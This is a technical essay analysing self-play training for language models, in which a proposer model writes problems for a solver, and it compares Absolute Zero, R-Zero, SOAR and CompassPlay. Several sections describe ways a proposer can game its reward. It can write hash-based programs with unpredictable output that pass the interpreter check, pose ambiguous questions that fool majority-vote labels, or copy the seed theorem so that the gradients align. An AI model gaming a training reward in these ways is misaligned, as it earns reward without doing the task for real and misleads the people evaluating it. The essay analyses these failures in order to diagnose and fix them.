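R-Zero uses a light penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. Setting β to this value gives a bound of 1,250 at *p* = ½, where the exact divergence is 49. The exact divergence grows as questions get harder, peaking at 94 when *p* is about 0.01. With so light a penalty on change, the best solver is almost always right, so the solver furthest from it is one that almost always fails. Accounting for GRPO's reward rescaling moves the peak even closer to zero.

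However, divergence measures how much the solver has left to learn, not how much it will learn from the next update. At *p* = 0.01 the solver has a lot left to learn, but if it makes ten attempts, there is a 90% chance that all of them will fail, and then it learns nothing from the question.

In R-Zero, the optimal solver in this argument always gives the majority answer, which was wrong for the question about the divisors of 360.

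The practical evidence for medium difficulty is stronger than the proof. Bae and colleagues trained models on existing mathematics problems with known answers, keeping only problems with solve rates in a band around one half. This raised the average over five benchmarks by 4.2% for a three-billion-parameter model and 4.5% for a seven-billion-parameter one, and it overtook ordinary GRPO in less than half as many updates. However, their solve rates measured correctness because the answers were known, and agreement with a vote does not measure correctness.

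### Competence now and competence gained

Zhao and colleagues' abstract describes a model that proposes tasks to maximise its own learning progress. Learning progress is a change in competence over time, so measuring it requires observations from at least two points in time, whereas the solve rate comes from only one.

*OMNI* (2023), which selects training tasks for a reinforcement learning agent, measures learning progress directly. It tests the agent at intervals and keeps two running averages of its success rate on each task, one of which lags behind the other. The gap between them is the learning progress. Before taking the gap, *OMNI* rescales success rates so that a rise from 0 to 10% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, which makes early success on a hard task easier to detect. A fall in success also counts, so the agent returns to tasks it has begun to forget.

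Suppose a proposer can write two kinds of task. Over three stages of training, the solver's success rate on the first kind rises from 20% to 50% and then 80%, while its success rate on the second stays at 50%. Absolute Zero's expected rewards for the first kind are 0.63, 0.50 and 0.20, or 1.33 in total. The second kind earns about 0.50 at each stage, or 1.49 in total, so the proposer earns more from the tasks on which the solver made no progress.

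Tzannetos, Gomes Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, worked out exactly how progress depends on the current success rate in a very simple case. On each task, the learner chooses between two actions. One never succeeds, and the other succeeds with probability *p*\*, so *p*\* is the best success rate that any learner could reach. They proved that a single update of a basic policy-gradient algorithm moves the learner's parameters toward the best policy by an expected amount of

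2η*p*(1 − *p*/*p*\*)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates. If a perfect learner would always succeed, *p*\* is 1 and the expression becomes 2η*p*(1 − *p*). It then peaks at one half, and the current success rate is a good guide to progress. This is also a better argument for R-Zero's peak than the one in its appendix, because it concerns what the next update achieves.

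If even a perfect learner would succeed only half the time, *p*\* is ½. The expected progress then peaks at *p* = 0.25 and is zero at *p* = 0.5, where the learner already chooses the right action every time. There, R-Zero's reward is at its maximum and Absolute Zero's is at three quarters of its maximum. A reward based on the current solve rate therefore depends on the assumption that the solver could, with enough practice, get every proposed problem right.

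Tzannetos and colleagues also assume that practice on one task has no effect on any other. Proposer-solver systems depend on the opposite, since the proposer's questions are useful only if practicing them makes the solver better at other problems. A solver might go from 50% to 100% on a question about an obscure formula and be no better at anything else. Neither the current solve rate nor progress on the question would reveal this. *CompassPlay* and the SOAR system instead reward the proposer for the effect of its problems on the solver.

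### A coin flip checked by an interpreter

The most obvious reason the best possible success rate can be below 1 is randomness. Randomness also causes what researchers who study curiosity in artificial agents call the noisy-TV problem. An agent rewarded for encountering things it can't predict may keep watching a television that shows random static, because it never learns to predict the next frame.

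The equivalent in Absolute Zero would be a program that returns 0 or 1 at random. Half of these programs would return the same value twice and pass the two-run check. A third run would reduce the share to a quarter, and ten runs to one in 512. Over many programs that pass, the solver's success rate will average one half however long it trains. If the solver guesses 0 and 1 equally often, the proposer's expected reward for a program that passes is 0.50, the same as for a sound task that the solver gets right half the time.

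The check lets half of the coin-flip programs through, but each one that fails earns −1, so a coin-flip program earns about −0.25 on average, less than any valid program.

The reward is lower still if the solver favours one side when guessing a coin flip, as a language model may. If it answers 1 in 90% of its attempts, its eight answers are often all right or all wrong, and the expected reward for a program that passes falls to 0.28. If it always answers 1, the reward is zero, although its success rate over many programs is still one half.

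A program that is repeatable but unpredictable avoids the −1:

```python
def f(words):
    return hash(words[0]) % 2
```

By default, Python picks a secret random number each time it starts and mixes it into the hash of every string. In Zhao and colleagues' published code for the check, both runs take place in the same Python session, so their results match and the program always passes. The ban on certain modules doesn't prevent this, because `hash` is built into the language. The solver can't work out the output from the program's text, so for an evenly guessing solver the program is a true noisy TV and earns the proposer a reward of 0.50 each time. A program that returns the first item from a set of words has the same defect, because the set's order depends on the hashes, and a proposer could easily write one by accident.

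A measure of learning progress works well in these cases because the recent and lagging averages would both stay close to one half, so their difference would be close to zero, apart from sampling error.

### A coin flip settled by a vote

R-Zero has no interpreter, and its closest equivalent to a coin flip is an ambiguous question. Take "How many whole numbers are there between 10 and 20?" The answer is 9 if the endpoints don't count and 11 if they do. Suppose the solver has no preference and gives each answer half the time. Its ten attempts then split as follows:

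| Split of the ten answers | Probability | Reward | Passes the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 24.6% | 1.0 | yes |
| 6–4 | 41.0% | 0.8 | yes |
| 7–3 | 23.4% | 0.6 | yes |
| 8–2 | 8.8% | 0.4 | no |
| 9–1 | 2.0% | 0.2 | no |
| 10–0 | 0.2% | 0 | no |

The average reward is 0.75, and the question passes the filter 89% of the time. A well-posed question that the solver answers correctly half the time, with its mistakes spread over many different answers, has the same average reward and the same chance of passing. R-Zero's reward and filter therefore do not distinguish an ambiguous question from one of ideal difficulty.

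More ambiguous questions earn the proposer even more. With three equally likely answers, the average reward rises to 0.87 and the question passes 99% of the time, because the largest group usually contains close to half of the ten answers. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the question with two answers earns 0.88 on average and the one with three earns 0.96. A well-posed question with scattered mistakes can't earn more than 0.70.

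The filter removes fewer ambiguous questions than Huang and colleagues expect, because its lower limit is only three matching answers out of ten. If ten attempts produce four different answers or fewer, at least three attempts must share an answer, so the question can't fall below the limit. The filter would therefore nearly always keep a question with two or three reasonable readings, though it would remove one so garbled that nearly every attempt gives a different answer.

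Unlike the static on a noisy TV, which doesn't change in response to the viewer, a pseudo-label comes from the solver's own answers, so training on it affects later votes. If six of the ten attempts give 9, training makes that answer more likely, and the majority for 9 will probably be larger at the next vote.

If each round of training on such questions triples the odds of the answer 9, the share of attempts that give it rises from 50% to 75%, 90% and then 96%. Agreement with the label nearly doubles, but the solver has only learned to leave out the endpoints, which may or may not be what the author of a future question intends.

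R-Zero's expected reward for the question falls over the same rounds, from 0.75 to 0.49, 0.20 and 0.07. The proposer can't earn reward from one ambiguity indefinitely, though it could from a program whose output is truly unpredictable. It has to find another ambiguity that the solver hasn't yet settled.

A progress reward would make matters worse here. It solves the noisy-TV problem because success on pure noise never improves, but success against a pseudo-label does improve. If a system computed learning progress from pseudo-labels, the proposer would earn reward throughout the rounds in which the solver was settling on 9. The table sets this case beside three others, assuming that training goes on until the solver has learned whatever its reward allows:

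| Problem | Measured success, before and after | Measured progress | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with an unpredictable output, checked by an interpreter | 50% → 50% | none | none |
| Ambiguous question, labelled by vote | 50% → 100% | large | none |
| Well-posed question, majority right | 50% → 100% | large | large |
| Well-posed question, majority wrong | 50% → 100% | large | negative |

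The divisor question belongs in the bottom row. Four of the solver's ten answers to it were correct before training, and if training succeeds, none will be. The solver's answers alone can't distinguish the three questions labelled by vote, either at one moment or over time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that when a model keeps arriving at the same wrong answer, nothing inside the system can correct it. Measuring progress helps only if the answers used to measure it come from a source other than the solver, such as a set of problems with known solutions.

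These figures are expected rewards for problems that already exist, so they don't show whether a trained proposer will find such problems. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the model already shows occasionally, and R-Zero's prompt asks for competition problems, which are usually precise. The proposer also gets only five updates per iteration, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. But as the solver improves, it becomes harder to write a well-posed question that the solver gets right half the time, while a vague one takes no more skill than before. Which effect is stronger depends on how often the proposer writes unclear questions to begin with, and no formula for the reward includes that rate.

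## Experiments that change only the proposer's reward

The simplest way to test a proposer's reward is to keep the whole system running and switch off the proposer's updates.

### Leaving the proposer untrained

Zhao and colleagues removed the proposer's reward from Absolute Zero on Qwen2.5-7B, while the model went on writing tasks and learning to solve them. Its mathematics average still rose from 27.5 to 36.0, compared with 38.4 in the full system, and its coding average rose from 52.0 to 54.8, compared with 55.2. Training the proposer therefore accounted for less than a quarter of the gain in mathematics and about an eighth of the gain in coding. Zhao and colleagues accept that this training "may not be the most critical factor" and suspect that the two roles interfere with each other when one model learns both.

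The proposer in this test wasn't frozen, because it shares its weights with the solver. Its tasks could still change as the solver learned.

*CompassPlay* repeats the comparison with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, using three runs of the full system and one run that trained only the solver. The full system scored 1.9 points higher in coding and 0.3 points lower in mathematics. Its runs had a standard deviation of 0.7 points in coding and 1.1 in mathematics, so the mathematics difference is well within the variation between runs. The coding difference is more convincing, but it depends on a single solver-only run.

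For R-Zero, Huang and colleagues trained solvers on questions from a proposer that had not been trained to write them. This is a cleaner test because R-Zero's proposer and solver are separate models.

| System and starting model | Subject | Start | Untrained proposer | Trained proposer | Added by training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | mathematics | 27.5 | 36.0 | 38.4 | 2.4 |
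| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | coding | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.2 | 0.4 |
| Absolute Zero re-run, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | mathematics | 40.5 | 48.0 | 47.7 | −0.3 |
| Absolute Zero re-run, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | coding | 46.6 | 55.0 | 56.9 | 1.9 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base | mathematics | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 | 4.9 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B-Base | mathematics | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 | 1.6 |
| R-Zero, OctoThinker-3B | mathematics | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 1.8 |
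| R-Zero, OctoThinker-8B | mathematics | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 1.5 |

The untrained proposer produced about two thirds of R-Zero's gain on Qwen3-8B-Base, but only a third or less on the other three models. In general reasoning, the untrained proposer's questions lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's average from 31.98 to 31.29, while the trained proposer's questions raised it to 34.50. These results best support the view that training the proposer matters.

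These gains don't all come from the learnability reward, because R-Zero's proposer also learns from the repetition penalty. When Huang and colleagues removed the penalty on the 4B model, the solver averaged 45.76 in mathematics and 28.73 in general reasoning. With an untrained proposer, it had averaged 45.01 and 28.52, so training the proposer for difficulty alone was hardly better than not training it. Difficulty may still matter in combination with the penalty. Training a proposer on the penalty alone would help separate the two effects, but the ablation doesn't include that test.

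Variety may also explain why Absolute Zero depends less than R-Zero on training its proposer. Absolute Zero's proposer sees earlier tasks, unlike R-Zero's. Without them, the mathematics score fell by 5.3 points, more than twice as much as when the proposer was left untrained.

### Changing the target difficulty

Another way to test the reward is to keep training the proposer but favour a different solve rate. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* did this by replacing Absolute Zero's proposer reward with R-Zero's, which favours easier tasks. Validation accuracy fell by 2%, and entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, barely changed. The paper infers that R-Zero's gains come from parts of the system other than its proposer reward.

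That inference goes further than the experiment supports. In R-Zero, a question on which only a quarter of the attempts agree is likely to have an unreliable pseudo-label, and favouring agreement near one half steers the proposer away from such questions. Absolute Zero does not need this, because the interpreter's answers are as reliable for hard tasks as for easy ones. The same formula could therefore suit R-Zero and slightly harm Absolute Zero. The paper also does not report variation between runs, so a difference of 2% is hard to interpret.

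In a separate run, the three-billion-parameter coder model was not trained in the proposer role, and entropy fell more slowly than in the standard system. According to the paper, this is because a model trained in both roles is under twice as much pressure to settle on a few kinds of output. Training the proposer may therefore remove some of the variety that the solver needs.

The paper nevertheless calls the proposer the critical component, partly because the tasks it proposed became harder. Among 800 deduction tasks from different stages of training, later ones had lower solve rates. But the paper has no matching sample from a frozen proposer, so this trend may be partly due to the shared weights as well as the reward.

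In the paper's benchmark tests, the trained models solved more problems than their starting models when both had a few attempts at each problem, but the starting models caught up when both had many. Self-play seems mainly to have made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. A harder test is whether a model can write problems that help it learn to solve ones it almost never solves.

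### A reward for measured improvement

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, designed a system called SOAR for this purpose. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, attempt problems from two competition collections, MATH and HARP, 128 times each. They kept only the problems it never solved, which were 719 of the 5,000 they took from MATH and 1,428 of the 4,768 in HARP. They used half of each set for training and half for testing.

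The model may still occasionally solve such problems. If it solves a problem once in 400 attempts on average, it has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row and an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 32. But successes this rare give ordinary reinforcement learning almost nothing to reinforce.

SOAR starts with two copies of the model, a proposer and a solver. The proposer writes easier problems, and its reward is the solver's improvement on the hard ones after training on them. This requires one training loop inside another:

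```python
for step in range(200):                         # outer loop: the proposer
    sets = [proposer.write(64) for _ in range(4)]
    hard = sample(hard_training_problems, 64)
    before = accuracy(solver, hard)

    for k in range(4):                          # inner loop: the solver
        copies[k] = [train(copy(solver), sets[k], updates=10)
                     for _ in range(4)]
        reward[k] = mean(accuracy(c, hard) for c in copies[k]) - before

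    if recent_average(reward) > 0.01:           # over three steps
        best = index_of_highest(reward)
        solver = median_copy(copies[best])
        saved_questions += sets[best]

    proposer.update(sets, reward)
```

Suppose the solver initially answers one of the 64 hard problems correctly. Four copies of it then train on the same set of new questions and answer two, three, one and two of the hard problems correctly. Their average is two, one more than the initial score, so every question in the set gets a reward of 1/64, about 0.016. The proposer's update makes these questions more likely if that reward is above the average for the other three sets, and less likely if it is below.

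SOAR normally discards the trained copies after each step. When recent rewards average more than 0.01, it keeps one of the copies as the new solver, and from then on the proposer earns reward only for improving on that model. In one run on HARP, the proposer's reward rose until the solver was replaced, then fell, and rose again before the next replacement.

The proposer never sees the hard problems. It writes a question and an answer from a prompt that lists broad topics such as algebra and geometry. No program checks the question or the answer, so a question that is ambiguous or has a wrong answer can still earn reward if the set it belongs to helps the solver.

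For comparison, Sundaram and colleagues trained other proposers with a learnability reward. The solver attempted each question 32 times, and the proposer's reward was one minus the solve rate, or zero if every attempt failed. By the same calculation as for Absolute Zero, the expected reward peaks at a solve rate of about 11%, where it is 0.87, compared with 0.50 at a solve rate of 50%. Sundaram and colleagues, however, describe the reward on their project page as favouring questions with a solve rate of about 50%.

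They then trained new solvers on the hard problems and 128 questions from a finished proposer. The table shows the percentage of unseen hard problems that these solvers answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, with the standard deviation across runs. The table also includes the questions SOAR saved during training, between 128 and 256 per run. OlympiadBench, a third collection, was not used in training any proposer.

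| Questions added to the hard problems | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 ± 2.6 | 8.2 ± 1.0 | 6.9 ± 2.7 |
| From proposers with a learnability reward | 14.1 ± 7.5 | 9.6 ± 2.1 | 9.1 ± 5.2 |
| From proposers with a progress reward | 19.1 ± 3.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 | 9.0 ± 4.0 (trained on MATH), 11.1 ± 2.9 (trained on HARP) |
| Saved by SOAR | 18.9 ± 5.3 | 12.3 ± 2.0 | 10.6 ± 2.7 (trained on MATH), 12.0 ± 3.0 (trained on HARP) |
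| 128 human-written questions from MATH | 21.8 ± 0.9 | 11.9 ± 0.9 | 14.6 ± 1.4 |

The progress reward did better on both collections used for training. The extra questions helped more than extra computation, since quadrupling the number of attempts per hard problem in MATH without adding questions reached only 12.4. The trained proposer had learned to write useful exercises but was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems.

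Much of the difference between the two rewards comes from one of the three proposers trained for learnability, whose questions gave solvers little or no improvement on any of the three collections. At least one of the other two worked very well. The four proposers trained for progress on each collection gave results similar to one another. This suggests that the progress reward is more dependable, but three proposers are too few to show how often the learnability reward fails.

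Sundaram and colleagues also estimated how varied the questions were, using the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinctly different questions in a set of 128. They used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether each question was well posed and whether its answer was correct.

| Source of the questions | Vendi score | Well posed | Correct answer | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
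| Untrained proposer | 34.9 | 53.6% | 23.2% | 42.4% |
| Learnability reward | 10.8 | 63.5% | 55.5% | 33.6% |
| Progress reward | 32.0 (MATH), 34.7 (HARP) | 70.0% | 36.5% | 21.3% |
| Saved by SOAR | 28.3 | 64.6% | 32.8% | 31.3% |

The learnability reward removed about 70% of the variety, even as it climbed smoothly. But it also produced the highest share of correct answers, probably because it gives the proposer nothing when the solver never matches the proposer's answer, as usually happens when that answer is wrong.

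Sundaram and colleagues conclude that for a solver stuck on hard problems, the variety and structure of questions matter more than correct answers. The loss of variety is a reasonable explanation for the weaker results, but the evidence on wrong answers is less clear. One saved question asks for the value of *x* in the equation *f*(*x*) = (*x*² + 1)/(*x* − 1), without giving a value for *f*(*x*), and the proposer's answer is 2. SOAR saved it because the solver improved after training on a set of 64 questions that included it, but the improvement may have come entirely from the others.

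The learnability reward was also at a disadvantage in this experiment. Absolute Zero and R-Zero both have ways of encouraging variety, and they reward each question separately. Here, SOAR's prompt stays the same, neither reward has a term for variety, and all 64 questions in a set received the set's average reward. The experiment therefore shows that a proposer trained for learnability can lose most of its variety when nothing else encourages it, but not that Absolute Zero or R-Zero would lose as much.

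### Estimating improvement from gradients

Training 16 copies of the solver at every step takes a lot of compute and gives only one reward for each set of 64 questions. CompassPlay instead estimates how much a single task would help the solver, without training the solver on it.

The estimate starts from a set of reference problems with known solutions. Let *L*(θ) be the solver's loss on those solutions, where θ stands for its parameters. The loss is low when the solver gives the solutions a high probability. Its gradient, *g*ref, is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest. Each proposed task has a gradient of its own, *g*, calculated from the task's verified answer. A small training step on the task moves the parameters from θ to θ − η*g*, where η is the size of the step, and the benefit to the reference problems is:

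*U* = *L*(θ) − *L*(θ − η*g*)

For a small step, the loss changes almost in a straight line, so a first-order expansion gives:

*L*(θ − η*g*) ≈ *L*(θ) − η(*g* · *g*ref)

Substituting this into the first equation leaves:

*U* ≈ η(*g* · *g*ref) = η‖*g*‖‖*g*ref‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. If the task and the reference problems pull the parameters in similar directions, the cosine is close to 1, and practice on the task should help. If the gradients are at right angles, practice should make no difference, and if the cosine is negative it should do harm.

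CompassPlay uses only the cosine as the reward, because the full product also grows with the length of the task's gradient. Suppose a model had two parameters and the reference gradient was (1, 0). A task with the gradient (3, 4) would have a product of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, while a task with the gradient (2, 0) would have a product of 2 and a cosine of 1. Rewarding the product would favour the first task, although most of its effect would be unrelated to the reference problems. The cosine is also proportional to the predicted benefit when every task gets a step of the same length.

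In single runs, the cosine scored 2.3 points higher than the product in coding and 3.0 points higher in mathematics over the last quarter of training. The product had led in mathematics for much of the run before its scores declined.

This is still a rough estimate of what the solver will learn, because it assumes that the solver imitates the verified answer, whereas training actually reinforces the solver's own successful reasoning. Gradients based on reinforcement learning would match the training more closely, but in single runs they gave lower accuracy with the same amount of compute.

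The main experiment used Absolute Zero's training loop with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and changed only the proposer's reward. The reference set contained 32 mathematics problems from MATH with worked solutions. The proposer never saw them, the solver never trained on them, and all the training tasks were still about code. A task could earn the alignment reward only if the solver solved it on some but not all of its eight attempts.

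| Proposer's reward | Runs | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (solver training only) | 1 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Difficulty, as in Absolute Zero | 3 | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 47.7 ± 1.1 |
| Gradient alignment | 3 | 58.4 ± 0.2 | 50.4 ± 2.9 |

These scores average 11 evaluations from the last quarter of training, which reduces the effect of a single lucky checkpoint. The alignment reward beat the difficulty reward on all eight benchmarks. In coding, its lead of 1.5 points is large compared with the variation between runs. In mathematics, its lead of 2.7 points is about the same size as the standard deviation of the alignment runs, so confirming it would take more runs. One of the mathematics benchmarks, AMC23, has only 40 problems, and the alignment reward's score on it varied by 6.6 points between runs.

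Training the proposer didn't improve results on every benchmark. On MATH500, the solver-only run averaged 66.1, ahead of 63.3 for alignment and 60.7 for difficulty. On AMC23, it scored 37.7, well behind 47.1 for alignment and 43.9 for difficulty.

### The cost of better information

SOAR and CompassPlay both give the proposer information that a solve rate doesn't contain. In these experiments, that information comes from problems that people wrote. SOAR used several hundred hard problems with known answers, and CompassPlay used 32 problems with worked solutions. These results therefore don't show that a system that needs no outside data, such as Absolute Zero, could do as well with a better reward formula alone.

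The reference problems might also be more useful in another role. On the hard MATH problems, adding 128 ordinary human-written questions worked slightly better than adding SOAR's. On HARP, the two kinds of question gave almost the same result, though training on all 6,750 questions in a standard MATH training set reached 16.2%, well above either. SOAR is therefore most attractive when people have hard problems but no suitable easier ones.

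*CompassPlay* doesn't report what happens if the solver trains directly on the 32 reference problems, or if the reference solutions come from an unrelated subject. The second experiment would show whether the direction of the reference gradient matters, or whether any reward that makes the proposer write different tasks would be enough.

A SOAR run with a three-billion-parameter model used 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or about 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours. CompassPlay's coding runs with a seven-billion-parameter model took 95 GPU-hours on average, compared with 71 for the difficulty reward. The difference between SOAR and CompassPlay is too large for their different GPUs to explain.

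With equal compute, the advantage of CompassPlay's alignment reward over the difficulty reward is smaller than in the table. After 60 GPU-hours, the two rewards gave scores within 0.3 points of each other in both subjects. After 69, the alignment reward led by 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. The difficulty runs ended soon afterwards, so the alignment runs' extra 24 GPU-hours may explain part of the final gap.

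*CompassPlay* also includes a direct but weak comparison with SOAR. No public code for SOAR was available, so the comparison uses a new implementation that differs from the original in five respects. It ran once, for 20 outer steps instead of up to 200. After 109 GPU-hours, the trained model scored 42.2 in coding and 33.2 in mathematics, below the untrained model on both. At each step, the 256 tasks shared only two to four different reward values, so the proposer had little information about which tasks were useful. The result shows that SOAR is hard to transfer to another training system on a small budget, but it isn't a fair measure of how well the original works.

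### Copying the reference

In theorem proving, CompassPlay gave the proposer a theorem that the solver had already proved, called the seed, and the proposer wrote a new statement based on it. Lean checked the solver's proofs of the new statement. The proposer's reward was the cosine between the gradient for those proofs and a reference gradient, which came from the solver's proof of the seed.

The proposer can easily make two gradients match by writing the same theorem again. If the seed states that *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*, the proposer can write *x* + *y* = *y* + *x*, and the proof will be practically the same. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible statements shared more than four fifths of their tokens with the seed. In a separate check at iteration 39, 77.5% were identical to the seed apart from names and spacing, compared with 0.3% under the difficulty reward.

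In the coding experiment, the proposer never saw the reference problems, so it couldn't copy them. SOAR also keeps its hard problems out of the prompt. Sundaram and colleagues mention that in early trials, a proposer given sample questions often copied them.

To discourage copying in theorem proving, CompassPlay multiplied the cosine by a novelty factor, equal to one minus the share of tokens that the new statement and the seed have in common, so an exact copy earned nothing. Copying stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 onward. After 93 iterations, the solver had proved as many of the 3,323 target theorems as it did in 150 iterations with the difficulty reward, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. By iteration 150, however, it had proved 2,031 theorems with the new reward and 2,010 with the difficulty reward, a difference of only 21, with one run of each.

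The proposer that copied did surprisingly little harm to its solver. Between iterations 15 and 115, that solver had proved an average of 3.1 more targets than the solver trained with the difficulty reward, although 71% of the proposer's eligible statements were still close copies at iteration 115. Rewarding novelty alone eliminated the copying but left the solver 7.9 targets behind the difficulty-reward solver, while the combined reward put it 13.6 ahead. Each of these differences is less than half a percent of the target set. The solver also attempts every unproved target in each iteration, so most of its progress may have come from those attempts, regardless of what the proposer wrote.

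## What proposers drift toward in long training runs

R-Zero's main results come from three iterations, and the solver's scores start to fall soon after. Researchers who extended such runs and read the generated problems found four kinds of fault. Some problems are ambiguous or ill-posed, so they have no single correct answer. Others have an answer but are contrived, in that most of their complexity serves no purpose. Some are trivial, and many repeat earlier problems in new words. Papers discuss ambiguity the most, but the clearest counts are of contrived and repetitive problems.

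### R-Zero's scores rise and then fall

Huang and colleagues ran four iterations of R-Zero on three sizes of Qwen3. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, which presents a modified R-Zero meant to keep its problems varied, ran the original system for five iterations as a comparison. The table gives the average mathematics scores:

| Model | Before | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
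| 0.6B | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 | not run |
| 1.7B | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 | not run |
| 4B | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 | 42.9 |

The 4B model gained 5.48 points in the first iteration and peaked at 6.49 points above its starting score, but by the fifth iteration it had lost nearly all of that gain. An 8B model held up better in Li and colleagues' experiments, scoring 54.69 after three iterations and 53.1 after five, still about four points above its starting score.

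Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models begin to decline later. The three models' scores do peak in order of model size, but the 1.7B model gained only 0.01 points in its second iteration, and its score rose again in the fourth. When one 4B model served as both proposer and solver, its score fell in every iteration after the first, reaching 43.89 in the fourth.

### What the label audits can't show

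An obvious explanation for the decline is that the solver trains on more and more wrong answers. To test the pseudo-labels, Huang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer 200 questions from each of the 4B model's first three iterations. The pseudo-labels matched GPT-4o's answers on 79% of the questions from the first iteration, 69% from the second and 63% from the third. With samples of this size, a fall of 16 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

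Huang and colleagues treat every GPT-4o answer as correct, and they read the fall as a rising share of wrong labels on harder questions. But the solver and GPT-4o may also disagree because a question has two reasonable readings, and the audit's 63% agreement rate is consistent with either explanation. If all the questions are well posed and GPT-4o is always right, the solver's majority answer is wrong on 37% of them. Suppose instead that the majority answer and GPT-4o's answer are both right on every well-posed question, and that the two models choose independently between two equally natural readings of each ambiguous one. They will then disagree on half of the ambiguous questions, so 74% of all the questions must be ambiguous.

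The evidence that the questions became harder has the same weakness. The solver from the first iteration gave the same answer as GPT-4o on 59% of the first set of questions and 47% of the third, but agreement would also have fallen if more of the questions in the third set had been ambiguous. Huang and colleagues could have asked GPT-4o separately whether each question was well posed, as Sundaram and colleagues did with Claude for SOAR's questions.

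A second audit used Gemini and 500 questions. Agreement was 71.0%, 56.2%, 48.8% and 42.2% over the first four iterations, which confirms the direction of the change. But the two audits differ by 14 points in the third iteration, almost as much as the whole fall in the first audit, so neither gives a reliable error rate.

Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the decline. They point out that the 0.6B model peaked when 70.6% of its labels matched Gemini's answers, while the 4B model was still improving at 48.8%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the 0.6B model improved when it trained on the questions with 70.6% agreement. Its performance fell only after it trained on the next set, where agreement was 53.4%.

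Still, the other results support their conclusion. The 1.7B model gained more than a point in its fourth iteration, when agreement was at its lowest (45.2%), so the level of agreement is a poor predictor of whether a solver's score will rise or fall.

### Questions that have no answer

The questions themselves give more direct evidence of ambiguity. Li and colleagues print 15 of R-Zero's questions, one from each iteration in number theory, sequences and combinatorics, to show how the questions grow more complex. The later ones do have more conditions and more invented definitions. But in every iteration, at least one of the three questions is defective:

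| Iteration | Question, shortened | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the smallest *n* for which *n*² has twice as many divisors as *n*. | A square always has an odd number of divisors, so no *n* works. |
| 2 | Residents form clubs of four. There are 126 times as many ways to form "these clubs" as to form one club. How many residents are there? | The question doesn't give the number of clubs. |
| 3 | Count the sequences of length *n* in which *k* times the *k*th term is always a perfect square, and find when the count is a multiple of 100. | The first term can be any square, so the count is infinite. |
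| 4 | Arrange the letters of MATHEMATICS with the vowels together in alphabetical order and no identical letters adjacent. | Alphabetical order puts the two As side by side. |
| 5 | Find the smallest *n* for which φ(*n*), divided by any divisor of *n*, leaves a prime remainder. | Every *n* is divisible by 1, which leaves a remainder of 0. |

In the last question, φ(*n*) is the number of integers from 1 to *n* that share no factor with *n* except 1. A later part of the question about MATHEMATICS is to find the probability that an arrangement ends in M, although there are no arrangements.

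Other questions only look difficult. One from the second iteration asks for the smallest perfect cube that is not divisible by any prime below 10 and whose digits multiply to a perfect square, and the answer is 1. A few are sound, including one from the fifth iteration that asks for the total number of inversions (pairs in the wrong order) across all permutations of the numbers 1 to 10 whose first five entries are in increasing order. The answer is 529,200.

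Li and colleagues chose these questions as illustrations, so they can't show how common the defects are, but they do show that R-Zero wrote impossible questions from the first iteration. To establish a drift toward ambiguity, one would have to count ill-posed questions in random samples from each iteration, which neither paper does.

### The same problems in new words

Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on its own data may lose variety or strengthen its existing biases. By Li and colleagues' measures, R-Zero's questions became more alike during training, even though the penalty for similar wording within a batch fell, which would normally indicate more variety.

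Three questions from different iterations ask how many ways there are to arrange the letters of MATHEMATICS so that no two vowels are adjacent. They differ only in wording, such as "Find the number of ways" or "How many ways can you". Another group asks for the smallest *n* such that *n*, *n* + 1 and *n* + 2 are divisible by 3, 4 and 5 respectively, or by 5, 7 and 11, or by 3, 5 and 7. The answers are 3, 20 and 54, but the method is the same each time.

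R-Zero's penalty misses much of this repetition because it compares only the wording of questions within the same batch. To compare solution methods, Li and colleagues had a code model translate each question into a short Python function with neutral variable names. A second model turned each function into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar code. For every new question, they retrieved the three most similar questions from earlier iterations and asked GPT-4o whether the new one duplicated any of them. In R-Zero, the share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84%.

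The absolute level of these figures means little, because GPT-4o had instructions to lean toward "duplicate" when in doubt. Two problems could count as duplicates just for both using modular arithmetic, and by that standard many human-written competition problems would be duplicates too. Part of the rise may also come from the method, because the store of earlier questions grows with each iteration, which makes a close match more likely even if the proposer hasn't changed.

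The comparison with R-Diverse is more convincing, because its store of questions also grew, but its share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53%. R-Diverse keeps the embeddings of past questions and subtracts this penalty from the proposer's reward:

½ max(0, *m* − 0.5) + ½ max(0, *a* − 0.25)

Here *m* is the new question's similarity to its closest match among the stored questions, and *a* is its average similarity to all of them. A question with *m* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.35 loses 0.25, which is half of R-Diverse's maximum difficulty reward of 0.5. R-Diverse also uses the embeddings to penalise repetition within a batch, and it takes 30% of the solver's training questions from earlier iterations.

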